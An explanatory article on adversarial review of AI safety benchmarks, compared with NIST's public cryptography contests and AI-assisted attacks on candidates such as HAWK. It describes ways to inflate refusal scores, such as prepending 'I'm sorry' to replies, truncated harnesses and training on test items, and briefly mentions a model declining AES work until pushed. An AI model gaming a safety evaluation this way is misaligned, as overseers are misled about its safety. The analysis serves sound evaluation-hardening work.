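# Post-release adversarial review of AI safety benchmarks and evaluation sets

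## What a safety benchmark consists of and what reviewers can attack

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a method for scoring the responses. Developers, researchers and regulators use it to support claims about an AI model, such as that it declines to help with crimes or lacks the knowledge to help someone make a weapon. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) notes that benchmarks will play a large part in deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act. After reviewing about 110 studies critical of benchmarks, the paper concludes that benchmarks need as much scrutiny as the models they evaluate.

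Post-release adversarial review is an organised attempt by outsiders to show that a public benchmark's scores do not support the claims people draw from them. Cryptographers have long worked this way. In a standardisation contest, the organisers publish candidate designs and let anyone attack them before one becomes a standard. In AI, even ordinary practices for careful testing are new. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance that the US standards agency NIST published in January 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

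### Five parts, in an invented example

An invented benchmark for chatbots has 100 prompts. Eighty are harmful requests, such as how to get into a neighbour's flat while he is out. The other twenty, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, are harmless but contain alarming words. A list records which prompts a good model should refuse and which it should answer. One script sends each prompt to the model and saves the reply. A second script searches the reply for ten stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I can't help", and records a refusal if it finds one. The score is the number of prompts on which the recorded behaviour matches the list. A model scores 94, and its developer announces that the model is safe for public release.

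The prompts are the items, the list is the answer key, the first script is the harness, the second is the scorer, and the developer's announcement is the claim. The glossary in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) makes similar distinctions, with separate entries for test items, evaluation software, scoring settings and the "construct" that a test should measure. That guide, by AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, deals mostly with tests of ability, but those tests have the same parts. A reviewer can attack any of the five.

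If 30 of the 80 harmful prompts are the burglary question in different words, the benchmark covers only 51 distinct harmful requests, and a model that has learned to refuse that one question gets 30 points. If every item is a single message in plain English, the score doesn't measure how a model responds to a user who works up to the burglary over ten messages.

The answer key can also be wrong. If its author labeled the frozen-program question "refuse", a model that correctly answers it loses a point, and an overcautious model that refuses gains one. With five such labels, a faultless model can score only 95, and any model that scores higher shares some of the key's mistakes.

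The harness determines what the model receives and how much of its reply is kept. If the script cuts replies off at 50 words, a model that apologises and then gives a burglary plan after the cutoff is recorded as having only apologised. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a misconfigured prompt format or a compressed copy of the model can change the model's behaviour in ways that are hard to see in the total scores.

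Reviewers can also attack the scorer, which classifies each reply as a refusal or as help. A scorer that searches for stock refusal phrases would count "I'm sorry you two have fallen out. Try the balcony door" as a refusal because it contains "I'm sorry", and "No, and please talk to him instead" as help because it contains no such phrase. Researchers use scorers this crude. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), for example, applies ten text patterns to XSTest, a published test of whether models refuse too much. The errors can be large. In *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026) checked a keyword rule from their own earlier experiments and found that it flagged 7,532 of 28,000 replies to harmless questions as refusals. An estimate based on a second language model's judgements put the number at about 138.

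All four of these can be sound and the announcement can still be wrong. A score of 94 supports the claim that this version of the model behaved as intended on 94 of these 100 prompts, but "safe for public release" is a claim about other prompts and other users. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the property that people say it measures. Using the same label for different measures makes the problem worse. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, found "safety score" used for strict non-leakage, for an equally weighted measure of personalised safety, and for a weighted measure of medical safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared scores from three benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, on the same 18 models and found that the three could not be used interchangeably as a single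 safety ranking.

### Attacking a model and attacking a benchmark

Red-teaming, or probing a model until it misbehaves, is separate from reviewing a benchmark. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes red-teaming from its guide and covers bugs in the evaluation itself under a separate heading.

The invented benchmark shows the difference. A red-teamer who extracts the burglary plan by asking for it as a film scene has found a fault in the model, but the score of 94 is still an accurate count of what happened on the 100 prompts. A benchmark reviewer might instead take a model with no safety training, which answers everything and so scores 20, and add a line of code that puts "I'm sorry" in front of every reply. The scorer now records 100 refusals and counts them as correct on the 80 harmful prompts and wrong on the 20 harmless ones. The score rises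 to 80, although the model still gives out the burglary plan every time.

The two activities overlap when the claim is about robustness. If simple rewordings of the benchmark's own prompts get past a model that scored 94, the finding counts against the model. It also counts against the benchmark, because readers took the score to predict how the model would handle such requests.

### Which way the error points

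The harm from a five-point error depends on its direction. The truncated replies and the misread apologies make an unsafe model look safe, and someone may release it because of its score. The mislabelled frozen-program question makes a safe model look unsafe. This can also do harm, by delaying the release or leading to further training that teaches the model to refuse innocent questions, but that harm is easier to notice and undo.

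The same fault can make a model look safer or less safe, depending on what the benchmark measures. On a benchmark that tests for dangerous knowledge, a harness that garbles replies would lower the score and make the model look safe. On the eighty harmful prompts of the refusal benchmark, the same harness would make the model look unsafe, because the scorer would find no stock refusal phrase in the garbled text and count it as help.

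Publishing the items also creates a risk of contamination, which occurs when a model gets information about the answers by some route other than the ability being tested, such as training data that contains the items. A developer who trains on the eighty harmful prompts may get a model that refuses those eighty and little else. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which concerns prompts built to get past a model's refusals, warns that such training inflates scores without improving robustness. On a test of dangerous knowledge, contamination would tend to make a model look more dangerous than it is.

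Developers have less reason to report benchmark errors that raise their models' scores. A company will probably write to the benchmark's owners if a bad label lowers its model's score, but reporting a lenient scorer that helped its model would mean arguing against its own result. This argument rests on motive rather than a count of actual reports, though Eriksson and colleagues list misaligned incentives and the gaming of results among the systemic flaws of benchmarking. Errors that raise scores are also harder to notice. The usual advice, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science repeats, is to read the records of failed runs and odd outputs first, but on a refusal benchmark, replies wrongly scored as refusals are recorded as passes. Outsiders, including rival developers, have more reason to check the passes.

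### Review before publication, and two surveys of what gets through

Most academic benchmarks go through peer review, in which a few specialists read a paper before a conference or journal accepts it. These reviewers work to a deadline, mainly from the text, and their job ends with the decision. Post-release reviewers start with the released files and code. They can run models that did not exist when the paper came out, and they produce a case for correcting or withdrawing the benchmark.

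In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give the broadest account so far of how much peer review misses. They started from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the rest. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. In a check on 50 articles, the model wrongly dropped one of the nine relevant ones. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read the 522 and kept 445. For each article, a reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its authors concluded.

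All 445 papers had passed peer review, but nearly all had at least one weakness. About half of the definitions of the measured property were contested. About 12% of the benchmarks drew all their items from conveniently available data, and another 27% drew some of theirs that way. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors said it did.

Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose a second model scores 91 on the invented benchmark, against the first model's 94. If each prompt is an independent draw, the standard errors are about 2.9 and 2.4 points, and the standard error of the difference is about 3.7, so the three-point lead could easily be chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that a missing test does not make every reported difference noise, but it does leave readers unable to tell which differences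 are.

Most of this evidence comes from benchmarks of ability. Alignment, the category closest to safety, made up 8.1% of the sample. The findings on sampling and statistics should apply to safety benchmarks too, since they aren't specific to ability. Problems with definitions are probably worse, because Bean and colleagues single out alignment benchmarks for targeting contested notions such as "harmlessness". The percentages are also less precise than their decimals suggest. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement corrected for chance averaged .524, which on a yes-or-no question would mean agreeing about 76% of the time. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. The reviewers also worked from the articles, and for one question they were told not to look in the dataset. A survey of this kind would rarely detect wrong labels and broken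 scorers, so it provides little evidence of how common they are.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined safety benchmarks specifically in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They searched conference papers and preprints for safety-related keywords together with "benchmark", checked the abstracts by hand, and coded the benchmarks in batches. New batches stopped showing new patterns at 160 benchmarks, and they continued to 210 to make sure. A second author cross-checked each author's coding. This stopping rule is better suited to cataloguing faults than to estimating how common each one is, and the paper defines safety broadly enough to include fairness and privacy. However, the counts are lopsided enough that neither limitation changes the overall pattern.

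| What Yu and colleagues counted | Benchmarks out of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use a fixed, predefined dataset | 186 | 89% |
| Test only known risks with predetermined triggers | 170 | 81% |
| Rely mainly or only on pass/fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Use isolated, single-turn interactions | 143 | 68% |
| State which risks they leave out | 72 | 34% |

The features in the first four rows are faults only when a benchmark claims more than they can support. A fixed dataset makes two models comparable, and a one-message test is adequate for a claim about one-message requests. The last row is therefore the most worrying, since two thirds of these benchmarks do not state which risks they leave out.

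Refusal rates, the kind of score in the invented example, get particular attention from Yu and colleagues. They argue that a refusal rate is a proxy for a proxy: the benchmark's authors first reduce "safety" to a set of prompts, then reduce the replies to a number, and nobody has checked how that number relates to harm. One of their illustrations uses published results for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on a real refusal benchmark called AIR 2024. The model refused 82.6% of the prompts about sexual content and 84.7% of those about violence and extremism, which looks like much the same performance. The authors then multiplied each failure rate by how often that kind of content turned up in a large collection of logged chatbot conversations:

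expected exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

For sexual content, this gives about 1.03% of all queries, or one in 97. For violence and extremism, it gives about 0.12%, or one in 830. These figures are meant only as an illustration, since the logs are not a representative sample of users and the calculation leaves out the severity of each harm. Even so, the two categories have nearly equal scores but exposures that differ by a factor of more than eight, and a reader could not tell this from the benchmark alone.

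## How cryptographic standardisation contests run their public review

A cipher scrambles a message so that only the holder of a secret key can read it. A hash function reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint, and nobody should be able to find two files with the same fingerprint. A digital signature lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since.

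A broken cipher still encrypts and decrypts correctly, so its users cannot notice the fault. When designers call a cipher secure, they mean that it resisted the attacks they could think of, which are the attacks they built it to resist. Users need to know whether it will also resist attacks that other people think of, and the best evidence is that skilled people have tried hard to break it and failed. A standardisation contest gathers this evidence before anyone depends on the winner.

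### The closed making of DES

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in the 1970s, had much less of a record. The agency that later became NIST publicly requested designs in 1973, but IBM and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, did the design work in private. According to an internal NSA history, parts of which the agency had to release in 2008 and 2013, NSA gave a security clearance to Walter Tuchman, who led the work at IBM, and brought him in to work jointly on the cipher. NSA helped to strengthen it against every attack except trying all the keys. It also pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so removing eight bits reduced the work of trying them all by a factor of 256.

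Outsiders could only suspect this, though they could read the finished algorithm. At a government workshop in 1976, the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie proposed a longer key, but manufacturers objected that DES was already close to the limit of what would fit on a chip. In 1978 Tuchman told an interviewer that NSA "did not dictate a single wire". IBM's designers had also known about differential cryptanalysis, an attack that tracks how small changes in the input spread through a cipher, but disclosed this only after other researchers had published the attack.

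### The call and the entries

NIST asked the public how to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), its replacement for DES, before inviting entries. It announced the plan on 2 January 1997, took written comments, held a workshop in April and issued the formal call on 12 September. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001) recount in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* that the cipher had to be unclassified, public and royalty-free worldwide, and had to encrypt 128-bit blocks under keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Entrants knew in advance that security would come first, ahead of cost (which covered licensing, speed and memory) and qualities such as flexibility and simplicity.

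Later calls set more exact targets. *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024) describes the security requirements in NIST's 2022 call for digital signatures that would withstand quantum computers. An attacker who can obtain valid signatures on messages of their choice, picking each message after seeing the last signature, should still be unable to sign any new message, even a meaningless one. NIST also asked each team to place its design in one of five strength classes. An attack that needs less computing power than the class requires refutes the team's claim, even if the attack is impractical to run.

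Reviewers therefore knew what they had to disprove. This is often unclear to reviewers of AI safety benchmarks, because most of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues examined include no statement of their limits.

Each signature team submitted a written specification, a summary of the known attacks with estimates of the computation they would require, and statements about patents. It also submitted working C code, in a plain reference version and a fast one, and a set of known-answer tests, which list inputs with their correct outputs so that anyone who writes their own version can check it. The specification describes the design in full, and only the key is secret once the design is in use.

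NIST received 50 signature packages in June 2023 and accepted 40. At this stage it checked only whether they were complete, and deliberately ignored security and speed. In the larger post-quantum contest that began a few years earlier, NIST had accepted 69 of 82 entries. This approach let in some weak designs, but they came with full documentation that anyone could use to attack them.

### Attacking weakened versions

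Reviewers can rarely break a serious candidate outright, so they start with an easier version. All five AES finalists scramble a block of text by repeating an operation many times, and each repetition is called a round. Removing rounds gives a weaker cipher with the same structure.

Rijndael, the winning design, has 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on key length. Its designers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, included an attack on versions with four, five and six rounds in their specification. Other researchers extended the attack to seven rounds by guessing one more round's worth of key. Another group reduced the computation needed and reached eight rounds, although their attacker would need the encryption of almost every possible block. The same group reached nine rounds out of 14 by assuming the attacker could also see messages encrypted under 255 other keys, each related to the secret key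 in a way the attacker chose.

Nechvatal and colleagues knew of no attack on the full version of any finalist, so none of this threatened anyone who used the full cipher. Almost all the attacks on weakened finalists required the attacker to choose more than 2³⁰ messages (over a billion) and have them encrypted under the target's key. Cryptanalysts are interested in any attack that needs fewer operations than trying all the keys, however impractical it is otherwise. With 128-bit keys, trying them all takes 2¹²⁷ attempts on average.

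The partial attacks did give a rough idea of each design's margin. By May 2000 reviewers had got through 15 of the 20 rounds of RC6, 9 of Serpent's 32 and 6 of Twofish's 16. One proposal was to turn this into a single number:

safety factor = rounds in the full cipher ÷ most rounds that anyone has attacked

Dividing a cipher's total rounds by the number attackers had broken gives about 1.3 for RC6 and 3.6 for Serpent. NIST looked at the round counts but declined to rank the finalists by any such figure. One problem was how to count the rounds. MARS has 16 central rounds that use the key, with 16 mixing rounds around them that don't. Attackers had broken 11 of the central rounds with the mixing rounds removed and 5 with them in place, so the ratio is either 1.5 or 3.2.

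The other problem was that the ratio depended on how much attention a design received. A design that looks easy to analyse attracts more attackers, so it gets a worse ratio because it has had more scrutiny. A novel design that few people know how to attack looks strong. Ranking safety benchmarks by the number of faults that outsiders had reported would create the same problem.

### Comments, conferences and elimination

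The public had from August 1999 to 15 May 2000 to comment on the five AES finalists. NIST received 136 sets of comments and posted them all on its website. Researchers submitted 37 papers for the April 2000 conference, and NIST posted those several weeks ahead so that attendees could read them beforehand. Only 24 were on the formal programme, but NIST treated all 37 as official comments. NSA also took part, this time openly, and NIST published the agency's hardware designs for all five finalists and its report on how fast they ran.

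Between conferences, discussion continues in public forums. In May, NIST named the nine remaining signature designs in the thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026). Within three hours, Thom Wiggers, who maintains a public tool for comparing the designs, had added a page for the new round. The next day, John Preuß Mattsson asked whether NIST might standardise some of the nine without another round of review. Another participant, Daniel Apon, commented on a line in NIST's report about two designs whose security rests on fairly new assumptions. He interpreted it to mean that the research community should test those assumptions and NIST would adjudicate.

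The conferences also show NIST what attendees think of the candidates. At the second AES conference, in March 1999, the audience voted on all 15 candidates. Rijndael got 77 votes in favour and one against, while Frog and LOKI97 each got one in favour and 86 against. The choice remained NIST's, but the five finalists it named that August were the designs with the largest majorities.

Cutting the list at the end of each round lets reviewers concentrate on fewer designs. NIST has used the same method in its later contests. In the SHA-3 contest, which ran from 2007 to 2012, it chose a hash function to supplement the older ones. In the post-quantum process, which began in December 2016, it is seeking digital signatures and ways of agreeing on a secret key that a quantum computer couldn't break. NIST (2019) announced that 26 candidates had survived the first round, and the second round left seven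 finalists and eight alternates. Most of the first winners relied on the same branch of mathematics, structured lattices, so NIST opened a separate call for signatures to find alternatives.

| Contest | Accepted at the start | Left after the first round | Left after the second round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 15 (1998) | 5 (1999) | 1 (2000) | Rijndael |
| SHA-3 | 51 (2008) | 14 (2009) | 5 (2010) | Keccak (2012) |
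| Post-quantum process | 69 (2017) | 26 (2019) | 15 (2020) | 4 designs in 2022, a fifth in 2025 |
| Additional signatures | 40 (2023) | 14 (2024) | 9 (2026) | Third round under way |

The 14 signature designs of 2024 came from 15 entries, because two teams with similar designs had merged. HAWK, one of the nine designs left in 2026, has since been withdrawn after an attack on it was found with an AI model.

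Organisers can drop a candidate even if nobody has successfully attacked it. When NIST cut the SHA-3 field from 14 to five, it said it had passed over some exceptionally fast designs because something about them made its staff "nervous", although they knew of no clear attack. It dropped others partly because too few people had published any analysis of them, so a lack of known attacks was weak evidence that they were secure.

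### Changing or withdrawing a candidate

Between rounds, teams may make changes to their designs, which NIST calls "tweaks". A tweak can repair a fault that reviewers have found, but it also makes earlier analysis less relevant because that analysis was of a slightly different design. Several SHA-3 candidates were eliminated partly because their teams had changed them so much.

AES teams could propose tweaks to their ciphers at the end of the contest's first round. During the second, a number of commenters asked for more encryption rounds in some of the ciphers, mostly Rijndael and RC6, to widen the safety margin. NIST refused. The commenters disagreed on how many rounds to add and to which ciphers, and for some ciphers it wasn't clear how the longer version would derive its extra keys from the original key. Someone would also have had to redo or estimate all the speed measurements. The designers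 hadn't asked for the change, and Rijndael's designers had defended their existing number of rounds.

Teams can also withdraw their designs, as several SHA-3 entrants did after other people broke them. Other SHA-3 teams refused to concede despite serious published weaknesses, and their designs did not advance. In the signature contest, the submitter of 3WISE agreed that the scheme was insecure but left it in, hoping that people would learn from studying it.

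### Why outsiders attack

NIST published the list of accepted SHA-3 entries on 9 December 2008. Three days later Danilo Gligoroski, whose team had entered a design called Edon-R, posted a note reporting that a competing design, Cheetah, failed to resist a well-known kind of attack. Two of Cheetah's three designers, Dmitry Khovratovich and Ivica Nikolić, published an attack on Edon-R the same year with another researcher. Rivals make good reviewers because they understand this kind of design and their own chances improve when a competitor is eliminated.

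Researchers who haven't entered a contest can still publish papers by attacking the candidates. Academic cryptographers advance by publishing, and a contest provides named targets and a conference with an interested audience. Partial attacks are publishable too, so a researcher who spends months on a candidate without breaking it will often have something to report. Someone who finds nothing has less to write up, which is partly why a lack of published attacks is hard to interpret.

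NIST's own staff also take part in the public review. Maxime Bros and Ray Perlner, who helped write the 2024 signature report, worked with Pierre Briaud on a published attack on the candidate HPPC.

These rewards depend on other people accepting that the attack works, which is often easy to establish in cryptography, whatever the critic's reputation or the designer's objections. If someone claims to have forged a signature, anyone can run the design team's checking program on it and see whether it passes. Someone who claims to have broken a hash function can prove it by producing two different files with the same fingerprint.

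Attacks that need too much computation to run are harder to judge. Other cryptanalysts have to check the reasoning, which can be wrong, or test parts of it on a smaller version of the cipher. The Twofish team reported an attack on nine rounds of its own cipher and later explained why it didn't work. The best such attack they then knew of worked on six rounds, or seven with some of the key-mixing steps removed.

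Some faults in AI safety benchmarks can be proved in the same way. For example, anyone can confirm that putting "I'm sorry" in front of every reply raises the invented benchmark's score. But running a program can't settle a dispute over whether a good model should refuse a particular prompt.

### Who decides, and what the public sees

NIST chooses the winning design after the public has attacked the candidates and commented on them. *NIST goes public to keep federal secrets* (Jackson, 2001) lists the members of the team that selected AES, whom NIST drew from its own security staff. The team considered scoring each finalist numerically but decided against it because too many of the criteria were matters of judgement, the commenters disagreed about how to weigh them, and a formula adopted without public debate would have looked unfair. The team compared the designs one area at a time and drafted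 its report as it went. NIST's slides on the selection stress that the team chose only at the end.

Outsiders could see why NIST chose Rijndael as the AES. NIST credited Serpent with a high security margin and Rijndael with an adequate one, but picked Rijndael for its combination of security, speed and flexibility. Someone who would have given the margin more weight can see exactly where they disagree with NIST. Bruce Schneier, whose team had lost with Twofish, wrote afterwards that he had nothing but good things to say about the process.

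NIST also publishes its reasons during the contest. *Status Report on the First Round of the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) explained the choice of the five finalists, and the report on the first post-quantum round came out in 2019, the day after the announcement. These reports vary in how much they explain. Alagic and colleagues focus on why the 14 surviving signature designs advanced and give no detailed reasons for rejecting the others. They mention that a few designs advanced partly because they were unusual and elegant, a judgement that an outsider would struggle to check.

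NIST's selection meetings are closed. The 2024 report has 17 authors and thanks six more colleagues for reviewing the candidates and taking part in "numerous meetings" about the selection, but the public has no record of who argued for what. NIST also draws on its own private work, and credits the choice of the latest nine candidates to "public feedback and internal reviews" (NIST, 2026). The rules for tweaks are partly private too. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) says the teams would get the details in a separate message. Comments that the public sends to NIST, however, are subject to release under the Freedom of Information Act.

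A winning design still goes through drafting and public comment before it becomes a standard. NIST chose Rijndael on 2 October 2000, published a draft standard the following February and gave the public 90 days to comment. It issued the final standard on 26 November 2001, more than four years after the formal call, and committed to re-evaluating it every five years. The post-quantum process has taken longer. NIST chose its first four designs in July 2022 and published standards for three of them in August 2024. It sent the draft standard for the fourth, Falcon, for internal approval in August 2025 but had not published it by April 2026.

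## How well contest review has caught flaws

If an organiser drops every broken design, the list announced at the end of each round contains only designs that no one has yet broken, whether the review was good or bad. Outsiders learn how many weak designs got through only if attackers keep working on the remaining designs in the following years.

### Counting the broken designs

*Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) tracks all 69 designs that NIST accepted into its post-quantum process in 2017. By December 2023, 48% of them had been broken. That included 25% of the designs still unbroken at the end of the first round and 36% of those that NIST chose for the second round.

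A design counts as broken if a publicly known attack on it takes less work than finding an AES-128 key by trying every key. That was the minimum strength in NIST's call, and NIST estimated it at 2¹⁴³ basic logic operations on an ordinary computer. Bernstein applied the test to the smallest serious parameter set in each team's 2017 submission. An attack that takes 2¹⁴⁰ operations therefore counts, although nobody could carry it out. Doubtful cases count as unbroken. Kyber's designers, whose design became the standard ML-KEM, estimated that breaking the smallest version would take 2¹⁵¹ operations, but said the figure could be wrong by a factor of up to 2¹⁶ in either direction. The true number could therefore be below 2¹⁴³, but that possibility doesn't make a design count as broken.

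The 48% covers every entry, so it mainly shows how hard these systems are to design. Many of the breaks came during the first round, when finding them was the purpose of the review. High break rates aren't unique to post-quantum designs. Bernstein cites an earlier estimate, based on the 15 AES entries, of about a one-in-three chance of a public break within a year.

The other two figures are better evidence about the selection. If NIST had kept every design that was still unbroken, a quarter of its second-round field would later have failed. Its experts chose a smaller field, and more than a third of their choices turned out to be broken. On this measure, NIST would probably have done better by choosing unbroken designs at random. There is no sign here that expert judgement reduced the risk that remained after the public attacks, which it is supposed to do.

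NIST's judgement may not have been as bad as this suggests. Designs that are still in the running get more attention from attackers, and weaknesses in discarded ones can go unnoticed for years. In 2026, for example, an AI model found a working attack on the encryption design KINDI and an error in its published security proof, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). NIST had left KINDI out of the second round. Bernstein also used the 2017 versions, so a design with a weak original counts as a failure even if its team repaired it before the second round.

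The groups are also small. NIST's second round had only 26 designs, so one more break would raise its rate by three or four points. Bernstein reports statistically significant differences across the three groups, but the exact gap between 25% and 36% deserves little weight.

All three rates are minimums, since they include only published attacks, and Bernstein warns that the true rates could be much higher. He did not compare contests with other ways of choosing a standard, so his figures can't show whether contests are safer. He also left out NIST's later rounds, which had too few designs and had given attackers too little time.

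### Rainbow and SIKE

A practical break can come late in a public review. Rainbow, a signature design, was one of seven third-round finalists in NIST's post-quantum cryptography process. In February 2022, more than four years after NIST accepted it as a candidate, Ward Beullens published an attack that could recover a secret key for the smallest parameters of Rainbow's second-round version in about a weekend on a laptop.

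SIKE, a method for two people to agree on a secret key, lasted longer. NIST advanced it to a fourth round in July 2022, and Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it a few weeks later. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the time needed at an hour on a laptop. The attack used extra information that SIKE's users had to exchange while agreeing on a key. Nobody has shown that the general mathematical problem behind SIKE is easy, but SIKE could not work without that exchange.

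Neither design had become a standard, but both had survived four years of review and were still insecure.

### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature design by an international team that included researchers at Leiden University and CWI, a Dutch research institute. On 14 May 2026 NIST named it as one of nine designs in the third round of the signature contest. It was the only one based on lattices, which are regular grids of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. HAWK disguises a grid that is easy to work with. The public key gives the lengths of a set of vectors that generate the grid and the angles between them. Anyone who can find short vectors that fit this description can forge the owner's signature.

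In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says other researchers had come close to an attack three or four times. In 2025 Daan van Gent and Ludo Pulles proved that a suitable symmetry of the lattice would halve the size of the problem, but they knew of no such symmetry in HAWK. NIST's report on the second round had also asked researchers to look harder at the problem HAWK relied on.

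The AI developer Anthropic found the symmetry with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly limited their guidance to project management. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy tried the key idea and rejected it as infeasible. Another made it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed on the attack. Anthropic says that finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model use.

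HAWK builds its lattice from a number system with several symmetries. Previous attacks on this kind of problem all used one of them, complex conjugation. The new attack uses another, which reverses the sign of the number that generates the system. For HAWK-512, one of the sizes meant for real use, this replaces work on a lattice of 1,024 dimensions with a search for the shortest vector in 257 dimensions. The computation needed for such a search grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the new attack needs much less of it.

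The designers had also published challenge keys for HAWK-256, a deliberately weakened size. Anthropic says the attack cut the expected number of operations needed to recover one of these keys from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* points out that these two figures are not in the technical paper. The paper gives the operation count for one step of the attack, which falls from 2⁶² to 2³⁸ by one method of counting and from 2⁷⁴ to 2⁵² by another. The program recovered working signing keys from two of the challenge keys in a few hours on one server.

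HAWK is still impractical to attack at the sizes meant for real use. By the designers' method of counting, attacking HAWK-512 now takes at most 2¹⁰⁸ operations, down from 2¹⁵⁰, and attacking HAWK-1024 takes at most 2¹⁸², down from 2²⁸⁸. But 2¹⁰⁸ is far below the 2¹⁴³ limit in Bernstein's count, so HAWK would be considered broken by that standard.

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published the attack with code and announced it on NIST's public forum. Daniel Apon replied there within hours that he had independently confirmed the result. The designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July. The designers had had several weeks to check the attack, and outsiders could quickly see whether a program recovered a key.

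Ducas told Leiden University that HAWK's design was less secure than the team had hoped, but that the underlying mathematics had not failed. Doubling the size of the keys would restore the lost security but remove most of HAWK's appeal, which was its efficiency. The team had knowingly taken a risk to make the design as efficient as possible, and Ducas said they had gone "one step too far". The attack does not affect Falcon, ML-KEM or ML-DSA, which are also based on lattices.

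A human reviewer had reported a separate fault in HAWK a month earlier. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) showed that HAWK lacked some extra protections that its specification claimed, including that a signature should be valid for only one message. HAWK's checking program barely examined the public key, so an attacker could register a malformed key under which a signature made entirely of zeros passed for almost any message. A 2024 conference paper had supposedly proved that HAWK had these protections, but Dao found that the proofs left out one case and that three steps assumed an honestly generated key.

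### AI systems as reviewers

An anonymous preprint dated 17 July described another attack on HAWK, weaker than the one Anthropic's model produced that month. Hengyi Luo later said on the NIST forum that GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, had produced it with minimal human guidance. For HAWK-512, this attack needs short vectors in 385 dimensions, while Anthropic's needs them in 257. The two attacks use different mathematics, so models from more than one company seem able to find such weaknesses.

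At $100,000 each, searches on all nine third-round designs would cost $900,000, which a government standards agency might well be willing to pay. However, the $100,000 figure comes from Anthropic, covers a search that succeeded, and excludes the researchers' time, which can be the larger problem.

Anthropic's other result from July shows why. The same model improved the best attack on a version of AES reduced from ten rounds to seven. The attack requires the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody can run it to see if it works. The model found it in about a week, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct. Neither was an expert in cryptography. Experts might have been faster, but there are few of them and they have other work.

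False alarms would also take up reviewers' time. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that models are much better at producing misleading results that look real than at producing real ones. On the NIST forum, Markku-Juhani Saarinen argued that AI-assisted attacks should always come with proofs that a computer can check or a working demonstration on a smaller target. Apon asked for a common standard for judging such claims, because they would otherwise overwhelm human reviewers.

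An organiser who ran a model on a candidate once and got no attack would learn little about the candidate. Mythos Preview at first would not attempt AES and produced messages saying that there was nothing easy to find. It made progress only after a researcher told it several times to keep looking for new ideas. On HAWK, the first copy of the model to try the successful idea abandoned it.

### An attack after standardisation

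Researchers keep attacking a design after it becomes a standard. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four theoretical papers on lattices, with results from unreleased Claude models. The most prominent result concerns ML-KEM, which sets up secret keys, and ML-DSA, which signs data, two of the standards that NIST published in August 2024. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that a new method could, in theory, let a quantum computer solve some of the mathematical problems behind them faster than any earlier method as the keys get larger.

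The method runs in quasi-polynomial time, so the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than exponentially. Such a method eventually beats an exponential one, but sometimes only at sizes that nobody will ever use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, 21 cryptographers who serve in a personal capacity, found that this was true of the new method. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest version of either standard, and known attacks need far less computation. One of the independent researchers who had read the paper before its release told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that the method was still a theoretical surprise.

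The two standards also limit the damage because they get stronger by adding components of a fixed size. If their designers had made each component larger instead, security against quantum computers would have grown much more slowly than people had believed. The review group expects others to improve the attack, and says the key question is whether the improvements will make the standards themselves easier to break.

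Anthropic says the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes these standards efficient. The other three papers raised its confidence in lattices without that regularity. Anthropic found no better attack that ordinary computers could run against any mainstream lattice system.

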